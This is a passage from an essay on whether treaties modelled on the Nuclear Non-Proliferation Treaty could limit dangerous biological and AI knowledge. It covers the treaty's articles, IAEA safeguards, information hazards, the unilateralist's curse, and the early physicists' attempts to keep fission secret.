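# Nonproliferation treaties for knowledge: the nuclear model and the case for and against it

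## What would a nuclear-style treaty for knowledge be?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a 1968 agreement that limits which states may have nuclear weapons. Five members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states and keep their arsenals for now. All the others renounce nuclear weapons for as long as they stay in the treaty. In exchange, the five promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body within the United Nations system, inspects the nuclear industries of the states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a press account of the conference that members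 hold every five years.

Some writers have proposed treaties modelled on the nuclear one for technical knowledge, chiefly in biology and artificial intelligence. Such a treaty would create a knowledge nonproliferation regime, a set of international rules limiting who may create, hold or pass on specified technical knowledge. The regime would include some means of checking compliance. The knowledge is usually dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a method for altering a virus can be used to develop vaccines or weapons.

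The NPT's opening articles already restrict know-how as well as hardware, which makes it a closer model for a knowledge treaty than it first appears. But its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, and nobody checks the know-how directly.

### The treaty, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published online by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has only eleven articles. Article IX separates the two classes of members by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India exploded its first device in 1974, as the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk (2023), so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto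 under Article VIII.

Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons. Article II bars all other parties from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking or receiving any assistance in making them.

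Neither article contains the word "information" or "technology", but on a plain reading "any assistance" covers an engineer's advice, a training course or a set of drawings as well as a crate of components. The wording also leaves gaps. Article I bans help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so one of the five nuclear-weapon states may still help another with its warheads. Article II, which governs the other 186 parties, bans making, seeking and receiving, but not giving. On the wording alone, a non-nuclear-weapon state that advised a country outside the treaty on weapon design would not breach Article II. It would breach Article III only if it also supplied nuclear material or specialised equipment without inspection. A treaty on knowledge that copied this language would have the same gaps, and they would matter more because advice would be the main thing it was meant to control.

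The articles also don't restrict knowledge itself. If a physicist in a non-nuclear-weapon state works out from published science how a weapon functions, neither the physicist nor the government has violated the treaty. The ban covers manufacture and help with manufacture, but the treaty doesn't define "manufacture" in a way that settles where study ends and building begins. This may have been realism as much as oversight. Robichaud observes in Asterisk that knowledge of how to build the bomb did not stay secret for long, and that even countries of modest means were able to develop one.

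Article IV, by contrast, preserves an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and it commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information" for those purposes. It is the only operative article that explicitly mentions information, and it calls for sharing it. But some peaceful knowledge is also most of what a weapons programme needs. Enrichment, the process that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, makes fuel for power stations and, taken further, material for bombs. Article IV does not mention enrichment. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nonetheless told a forum in Doha on 5 December 2026 that the treaty gives countries a right to enrich, according to Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país "existe un debate"* (2026). That is an inference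 from the general right to peaceful nuclear energy, and governments have disputed it for years. A treaty on biology or AI that combined a ban on dangerous know-how with a duty to share useful know-how would face the same dispute.

Article V of the Nonproliferation Treaty dates from a time when engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for projects such as digging canals. It promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions at a price that excludes research and development costs. Article I still forbids handing over the device, so a state would have received the service without the device or its design. Nothing came of the offer, but the idea of supplying a benefit while withholding the means of producing it also comes up in discussions of sharing AI.

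Under Article VI, all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, commit to negotiating in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline beyond "an early date", and the arsenals remain, which is why there are complaints that the treaty's two classes have become permanent. In May 2026, the review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations, its senior disarmament official, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters at the close that the treaty's obligations do not depend on such documents. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

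Article X lets any party leave. The state must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the extraordinary events that, in its own judgement, have endangered its supreme interests. Nobody has to approve. North Korea announced its exit on 10 January 2003 and declared that it would take effect the next day, on the ground that it had already served almost the whole notice period during an earlier withdrawal that it then suspended. A status note from NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that the other parties never issued a ruling on this, and that the general view puts the departure at 10 April 2003, when three months had run. Inspections had no separate footing: under North Korea's safeguards agreement, as ASIL's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out, the IAEA's rights lasted only while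 the country remained an NPT party. (ASIL is the American Society of International Law.)

The exit clause still matters. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the same Doha forum in December 2026 that membership had failed to protect his country's nuclear programme from American and Israeli attack. Ghanem (2026), in *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*, treated the speech as a sign that policy might change, though Infobae also reported him as saying that Iran remained a member and was not considering withdrawal. A right of exit is more awkward in a treaty on knowledge than in one on material, because a supplier can demand its fuel back from a state that leaves but cannot take back the training it gave.

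### What the inspectors count

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept them on all source and fissionable material (in practice mostly uranium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities.

The system relies mainly on bookkeeping. A plant operator records what the plant held at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock measured at the end. If a plant opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should close with 110. If the measured stock is 106, then 4 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the agency has to find out whether the cause is measurement error, material stuck in the pipework or deliberate diversion. Inspectors supplement the operator's records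 with their own measurements, seals, surveillance and samples.

The agency uses a unit called the significant quantity to decide how large a shortfall matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. For uranium below 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more from a plant over an accounting period.

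Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against the common mistake of reading the figure as the minimum needed to build a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at a correspondingly higher cost, so changing the number is a political matter as well as a technical one. The threshold is a convention, but it still works because a kilogram of plutonium is the same physical quantity in 2026 as it was in 1970.

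How often inspectors visit depends on another estimate, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency estimates days for material already in metal form and months for spent reactor fuel. For these estimates, it assumes that the state already has the facilities, has tested the processes, and has built and tested the other components. In its general inspection criteria, it also assumes that any country might be able to make a weapon.

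The most important fact about nuclear safeguards, for anyone who hopes to extend them to knowledge, is that inspectors do not try to establish who knows how to build a bomb. They proceed as though every state might know, and guard fissile material because knowledge cannot replace it. Robichaud makes a similar point in Asterisk, where he describes highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor for nuclear weapons and says the plants that produce them need special scrutiny. Articles I and II of the NPT forbid help with know-how, but the treaty's verification rests on the material.

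One partial exception is an older kind of IAEA agreement that covers only specified items, which may include information, according to the agency's glossary. The larger exception is the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. The agency developed it because it had learned in the early 1990s that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium. Inspectors had been checking what governments chose to declare. According to an IAEA account of the strengthened system, the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

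The IAEA's template, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), partly covers knowledge. A state that accepts it must declare the location and general nature of any research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that its government carries out or funds, even if the work involves no nuclear material. It must make every reasonable effort to supply the same information about private research on the most sensitive processes, such as enrichment. It must also submit its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including research. Inspectors gain access to more places, usually on 24 hours' notice and sometimes on two hours' or less, and may take samples of air, soil, water and dust to look for traces of undeclared work.

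Even so, the protocol covers the location and outline of research, not its findings. It exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research". The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and access is selective. States may also screen off parts of a site so that a visit does not spread sensitive information. This precaution is sensible, and it shows why knowledge is awkward to inspect, since an inspector who examines a secret design closely enough to verify it has learned it. The protocol is also voluntary, and about 140 states had it in force at the time of Robichaud's essay.

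Article III does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection at home. They accept it under voluntary offer agreements, in which the IAEA selects from a list of facilities that the state has drawn up, and the state may withdraw material from safeguards on the agreement's terms. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's findings for that year in these terms, and notes that India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on specified items.

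When inspectors find a breach, governments decide how to respond, and the IAEA itself cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements to find lessons for AI, describes how inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which may refer a state to the UN Security Council. The Council may then impose sanctions or authorise force.

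### Explicit, tacit and embodied knowledge

"Knowledge" covers things that behave very differently under control, and a treaty would have to specify which of them it meant.

Explicit knowledge is whatever people can write down and copy, such as designs, data, computer code and laboratory methods. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original where it was, so the bookkeeping described above can't detect it. A store comes up short if someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, but its accounts still balance if someone copies a file. No one can be confident of recalling explicit knowledge once it is out, because no inspection can show that the last copy is gone. Controls on it therefore have to act before release.

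Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact, and that documents alone do not convey. In a laboratory, it might be the ability to tell when a culture looks wrong, or knowing which step in a written procedure usually fails and what to do then. Because it travels with people, it spreads more slowly than a document, and controlling it means controlling hiring, teaching, visits and long collaborations. Such controls are more intrusive than controls on documents because they restrict people's careers. Unlike a document, tacit knowledge also fades if nobody practises it.

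Knowledge can also be embodied in objects. A machine tool contains the results of much engineering that its user need not understand. The difficult modern case is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, including people who could never have trained it. Weights can therefore be used like a machine tool, but they are stored and copied as a computer file. A treaty that regulated them as equipment would not stop them from crossing borders as easily as documents do, and rules written for documents would overlook that the recipient gets a working capability the same day, without an apprenticeship.

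Knowledge is hard to count, so proposals tend to look for a physical input to count instead, as nuclear safeguards do with fissile material. For AI the usual candidate is computing power. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, accepts that computing is more tangible than AI's other components, data and algorithms, but doubts that it can support a threshold like the 8 kilograms of plutonium that count as a "significant quantity". Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a threshold fixed today would soon be too high. Computing thresholds remain possible, but someone would have to keep revising them, and the NPT is a poor model for that because its cutoff date is fixed and it is nearly impossible to amend.

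### What a treaty could limit, and for whom

A knowledge treaty could limit the creation of knowledge by restricting certain experiments or the training of certain AI models. It could limit the passing on of knowledge through publication, sale, teaching or advice. It could also limit who may hold or use existing knowledge, for instance by confining a dataset to approved laboratories.

It could also be either a two-class treaty, which lets some parties keep what it forbids to the others, as the NPT does, or an equal ban, which forbids the same thing to every party. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, are equal bans. So is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Nuclear weapons are therefore covered by treaties of both forms, so the technology does not determine the form.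 The 2017 treaty reuses the NPT's phrase about assisting, encouraging or inducing, but Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* quotes it as a duty on each party with respect to "anyone", while Article I of the NPT binds only the five nuclear-weapon states.

| Treaty | Form | Creating knowledge | Passing it on | Having access to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
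| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two-class | No ban on research; the Additional Protocol adds a duty to declare some of it | The five may not help other states to make weapons | Other states may not seek or receive such help, but may keep what they learn alone |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Equal ban | No party may develop weapons | No party may help anyone to do what the treaty forbids | No party may seek or receive such help |
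| Biological Weapons Convention | Equal ban | No party may develop weapons; research as such stays lawful | No party may help any state or group of states to make them | No limit on holding knowledge |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Equal ban | No party may develop weapons; research for protection stays lawful | No party may help anyone to do what the treaty forbids | No limit on holding knowledge |

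All four treaties regulate weapons, and they restrict knowledge only where it leads to one. The biological convention depends largely on purpose. It forbids agents and toxins of types, or in quantities, that have no peaceful justification, so the same technique may be lawful in one building and a violation in another. None of the four bans a body of knowledge in itself. A full knowledge nonproliferation regime would, and it would therefore fill parts of the grid that these treaties leave nearly empty. An equal ban on creation might commit every state to prevent a listed type of experiment on its territory. A two-class limit on access might let a few states hold the weights of the most capable AI models while everyone else used those models remotely, on terms set by the holders, much as Article V of the Nonproliferation Treaty once offered states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful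 nuclear explosions but not the devices.

The two forms are also harder to separate for knowledge than for weapons. The chemical convention has required its members to destroy their stockpiles under inspection, which leaves them all in the same position, but nobody can destroy what a scientist remembers. A rule that forbids every state to share a certain method is an equal ban on paper, but in practice it creates two classes, because the states that already have the method keep it and the others go without. Only a limit on creating knowledge, set before anyone has made the discovery, leaves all parties in the same position, and that requires governments to agree on what is dangerous before they have seen it.

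A treaty of any of these designs would bind states, but much of the knowledge is held outside government. Nuclear weapons came out of a wartime military programme, whereas AI, as Kamel notes, came largely out of non-governmental laboratories. Each government would have to turn its promise into rules for companies, universities and individual researchers, so permitted access to knowledge would differ within countries as well as between them. Kamel suggests pairing caps on computing and export controls for AI with an equivalent of the NPT's bargain, in which those who accept limits get transparency and a share of the benefits. Wasil and colleagues found that both the nuclear and chemical regimes use this kind of benefit-sharing to encourage states to join.

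Whether such a treaty is worth attempting depends on whether its limits can work and whether they can be fair. To work, they would have to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge enough to matter, and outsiders would have to be able to tell whether states were keeping them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union secretly developed weapons while party to it, until defectors exposed the programme. The limits would also have to be fair to the states and people denied the knowledge, who would have to trust those allowed to have it.

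## Why would anyone limit knowledge by treaty?

Most limits on knowledge apply within one organisation or one country. Companies keep trade secrets, governments classify documents, and journal editors occasionally turn down a paper because they think it dangerous. The case for a treaty is that such limits are too weak for a small class of knowledge. It has four premises:

1. Some knowledge would let a few people do harm on a mass scale.
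2. Once that knowledge is out, nobody can take it back.
3. One discloser is enough to let it out.
4. Voluntary restraint therefore fails sooner or later, so everyone who could disclose needs to be under a common rule.

No single author set the argument out in this form. Technologists supplied premises 1 and 2 around the year 2000, and philosophers at Oxford later gave premise 3 a mathematical form. Premise 4 is partly a conclusion, and it is the weakest of the four, because the failure of voluntary restraint does not show that a common rule would succeed. Governments would still have to agree on the rule and enforce it.

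### From relinquishment to regulation

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide public in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine Wired. He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) might make possible. Nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large operations. The newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could misuse them. Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought it worse because the products, such as engineered organisms, could copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once.

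Joy rejected defensive shields as too slow to build and dangerous in themselves. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic course, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. As he told it, the United States had realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them. The biological and chemical weapons conventions extended the same renunciation to other states.

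Joy acknowledged that enforcing this would require an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open up their work in exchange for new protection of their intellectual property, and scientists would have to take an ethical oath and report violations even if doing so hurt them personally. Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. But he also wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work, and that the new technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses, which is a reason to doubt that verification is possible.

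Early critics attacked this part of the proposal, which belongs to premise 4. The Register (2000), a technology news site, called the verification regime impractical. Charles Piller, in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, objected that Iraq and the Soviet Union had ignored the Biological Weapons Convention and that the convention permits defensive research, which is nearly identical to offensive research. The convention also has no inspectorate, so Joy had no existing regime to enlarge. Max More, a writer on future technologies, called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

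The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, accepted premise 1. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that patients would lose treatments that the same research would have produced, and that countries and companies that held back would ruin themselves economically. Nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it resulted from a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry. A broad ban would also drive research underground, leaving the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

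The difficulty of working in secret weakens the last objection. Kurzweil assumed that work would continue "unimpeded" underground, but a clandestine group has trouble hiring, buying equipment and picking up tacit knowledge from colleagues. A ban could leave the worst people with most of the expertise, but with less than they would have had in an open field.

Kurzweil accepted some limits. He wrote that the question was at what level to relinquish, and he favoured "fine-grained" limits, such as a proposed guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He also trusted defence, pointing out that the damage from computer viruses had been less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. The comparison is not very reassuring for biology, because engineers can repair a network after an attack and learn from it, while a first engineered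 pandemic might kill millions before anyone had a vaccine.

James Hughes, a policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the dangers but favored regulation over renunciation because he thought bans unworkable. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) argued that states had never been willing to give up a whole technology that also had good uses, and that a ban on studying dangerous pathogens would prevent work on vaccines against them, including those that arise naturally. He thought self-regulation by scientists, industry or individual nations was also inadequate, although it could buy time while governments negotiated something stronger.

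Hughes modeled his alternative on arms treaties, above all the IAEA system, which combines peaceful use with inspection. International agencies would monitor research, verify that states kept their commitments, and have the power to trigger penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. National and international authorities would review certain kinds of research before publication. Hughes acknowledged that monitoring would have to be more invasive than nuclear safeguards because dangerous biological work can be done in a small laboratory, and that the idea of a "facility" hardly applies to AI.

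Hughes's own history of arms control is discouraging. The United States and Russia refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear facilities, and talks on adding an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention stalled after the American government pulled out of them in 2001. (Hughes writes that it left the convention itself, which it did not.) He makes a good case that the alternatives to regulation are inadequate, but he gives little reason to expect that states would accept regulation.

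### The 1918 influenza genome

Scientists reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, an opinion piece for the New York Times, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) agreed that this was "extremely foolish". They compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb and thought it more dangerous, since someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

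Under their proposal, scientists could keep studying the virus and publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain its severity, but would share the complete sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. This was a retreat for Joy, who had earlier wanted to limit the creation of knowledge and now wanted to limit only how it is passed on. The proposal was also less than a treaty, because the two men wanted international agreements "by scientific organizations" and left the role of governments for discussion. They called for a large programme to develop defences against viruses as well.

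The decision to publish had serious defenders. The journal Science, which had required the authors to deposit the sequence, ran an editorial by the Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, Sharp argued that the system was working because public agencies, scientists and journals had all taken part in the decision. The federation also reports that a statement by Anthony Fauci and Julie Gerberding, the heads of two American health agencies, stressed the prior review and the work's value for predicting and preventing pandemics. Neither defence contradicts premise 2. Kurzweil and Joy conceded that "un-publishing" the genome was like gathering horses back into a barn.

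*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), later supplied a vocabulary for such disputes. It defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A pathogen's genome is a data hazard because the danger lies in the details. An idea hazard can be dangerous without details. Knowing that an atomic bomb was possible, for example, already helped anyone who set out to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public, which spares an adversary from having to search for it.

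Any treaty on knowledge risks creating an attention hazard, because a published list of forbidden research would show an adversary where to look. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites two precedents: Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols convinced Japan that the weapons were useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. A treaty could avoid this by describing its subject vaguely, but then scientists would not know what it forbade.

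### The unilateralist's curse

Premise 3 obviously holds when the disclosers are spies or fanatics. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that it also holds when everyone involved wants only the common good.

In their model, each of several agents can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a discovery. Each agent estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If publication would in fact be harmful, most agents will see this and stay silent, but the one who most overestimates its value may still publish. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate in the group, even if the average is accurate. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who has most overvalued the item.

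Suppose each of *N* agents has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 10 research groups with a 5 per cent chance each, the chance of disclosure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. For 50 groups, it rises to about 92 per cent.

| Independent groups | If each has a 5% chance of disclosing | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
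|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |

With 50 groups, each would have to cut its own risk about fiftyfold to bring the overall risk back down to the 5 per cent that a single group posed.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that, once we know how harmful disclosure really is, knowing one group's decision doesn't help us predict another's. Real scientists read the same journals, attend the same meetings and depend on the same funders, so their errors tend to coincide. If the 50 groups formed 10 blocs that each followed one leader, the chance of disclosure would again be 40 per cent, and if all 50 followed a single leader it would be 5 per cent. The 92 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, provided that each group's chance of disclosing is 5 per cent. That chance would be higher if the groups shared a bias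 towards publishing, and a single reckless group can add more to the overall risk than all the others combined.

In the notes to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the risk that someone will take a harmful step climbs towards certainty as the number of agents grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be and the step is worse than that limit. Well-meaning scientists might therefore all hold back from something plainly catastrophic. The curse is most troublesome where people reasonably disagree about the harm, which is also where governments would find a rule hardest to negotiate.

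The usual real example is horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox that does not cause disease in humans. A Canadian team led by David Evans recreated it, and critics feared that the work would help someone recreate smallpox. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Whatever the reasons for the two rejections, they kept nothing secret once a third journal had accepted the paper. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred takes up work that the rest have rightly left alone.

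Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, but they do not conclude that the world needs a treaty. Such people might pool their evidence, discount their own optimism, or defer to a vote or an institution. If the evidence is itself the secret, pooling it means sharing the secret. Deferring to an institution can work, and their example counts against premise 4. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different sources, and the voluntary moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California settled on guidelines in February 1975. But that pause lasted less than a year, and limits on dangerous knowledge might have to hold for decades.

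The most direct argument for a treaty is that national rules only move the decision from individual scientists to governments. Even if every scientist obeys national law, the work goes ahead wherever the government is most optimistic about it. A common rule prevents this if every country capable of the work joins, but it can also create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues show that too little happens when any single party can block an action, citing the veto in the UN Security Council. A knowledge treaty that let any member veto publication would suppress a good deal of harmless science.

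Other critics accept the mathematics but question how much it matters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions already prevent most individual errors from doing much harm. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little damage, because later trials are meant to catch the side effects. Armstrong would reserve special caution for small risks of enormous harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. This would limit premise 4 to a few fields, though his examples include dangerous biology and future AI.

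History is a harder problem for the argument. Much scientific and political progress came from people who defied the consensus around them, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done more harm than good if everyone had followed it in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, bases its case mainly on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that some extra boldness helped. The reply is plausible, but it means that nobody can tell from the model alone whether a field has too much disclosure or too little. The 2013 version of their paper adds that better coordination strengthens groups that are already powerful. This is a particular worry for a treaty, because such groups would write it.

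### Is knowledge really the obstacle?

The other premises hardly matter unless knowledge alone enables mass harm (premise 1). In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) illustrates the purest form of premise 1 with a thought experiment about "easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a source of electric current. In such a world a ban on nuclear physics would come too late, and governments might have to confiscate the materials. Bostrom suggests that do-it-yourself biology could one day come close to this scenario by making it easy for anyone with basic training to kill millions. He concludes that stabilising such a world would take much stronger policing and global governance.

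The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), argue that policy on the misuse of synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, rests on a simplified picture. They argue that both the field's promoters and the officials who manage its risks have an interest in ignoring evidence that complicates this picture. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, conclude that such work would stay technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker.

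These are good reasons to doubt that published papers currently enable amateurs to cause mass harm, but they are less persuasive about the future. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can grow more hazardous as the techniques for using it get cheaper. Because nobody can take back a publication, its authors have to consider the tools readers will have in twenty years as well as the ones they have now.

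### Rediscovery and the value of delay

If someone else will make the discovery anyway, a treaty cannot keep the knowledge secret for good, but it may still delay disclosure.

A treaty that only delays the disclosure of a dangerous method can still allow time to develop a defence. Suppose that 10 groups know the method and that each has a 5 per cent chance of disclosing it in any given year. The chance that at least one group discloses it is then 40 per cent a year, and the secret lasts about two and a half years on average. If a treaty cuts each group's yearly chance to 1 per cent, the secret lasts about ten years on average. For a vaccine that takes six years to develop, this raises the chance that the method is still secret when the vaccine is ready from 5 per cent to 55 per cent. The treaty is unlikely to keep the method secret permanently, since disclosure within thirty years is still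 about 95 per cent likely.

That gain depends on having few capable people outside the treaty. If outsiders have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding and publishing the method, the chance of six years passing without publication drops from 55 per cent to 6 per cent. The members would then accept the drawbacks of secrecy for almost no benefit.

It also matters who would rediscover the method. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the feared attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably know an easily found fact already or soon will, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If the attackers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery is risky, because many of them could not have made it alone. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone might alter smallpox in a similar way.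 Another group at the same institution thought the result predictable. Withholding it would have kept little from experts like these, but might have kept a good deal from a novice.

Bostrom describes a case in which the state that leads in military technology does best by delaying its own research. A country far ahead of its rivals gains little security from the next invention, and the invention will eventually leak. If the country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing faster just moves both sides sooner to more destructive weapons. The leader should then advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. But it is hard to know how large the lead is. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war came, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working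 on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

Delay helps only if defenders use the time, and secrecy can prevent that. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed. As Lewis and colleagues recount, withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their tests contradicted the original finding about the antitoxins.

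## Did controls on know-how slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than officials expected in the 1960s. The number stayed low because governments kept designs and methods secret, bomb material and the equipment to make it were scarce, and most governments that could have built a bomb decided against it. Of these causes, only secrecy is a direct precedent for a treaty on knowledge. Secrecy delayed determined states by a few years at most. The difficulty of making bomb material delayed countries for longer, and governments' decisions not to build a bomb explain most of the gap between the forecasts and the actual number.

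### The physicists' attempt to keep fission secret

Scientists were the first to try to control nuclear knowledge. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases particles that set off more. He feared it could lead to a bomb, so he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, recounts that Britain's leading physicists found secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the forms he then had in mind.

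In January 1939 news spread that chemists in Germany had split the uranium atom. Until then only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Within about a week of the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). By then nobody could have kept the idea secret, but physicists could still withhold the evidence that it would work, above all the number of neutrons that each fission releases.

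Under Szilard's plan, authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt secured their credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Fermi's first response to secrecy was "Nuts!", but he agreed to abide by his colleagues' majority view, and they asked the Physical Review to delay their papers. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

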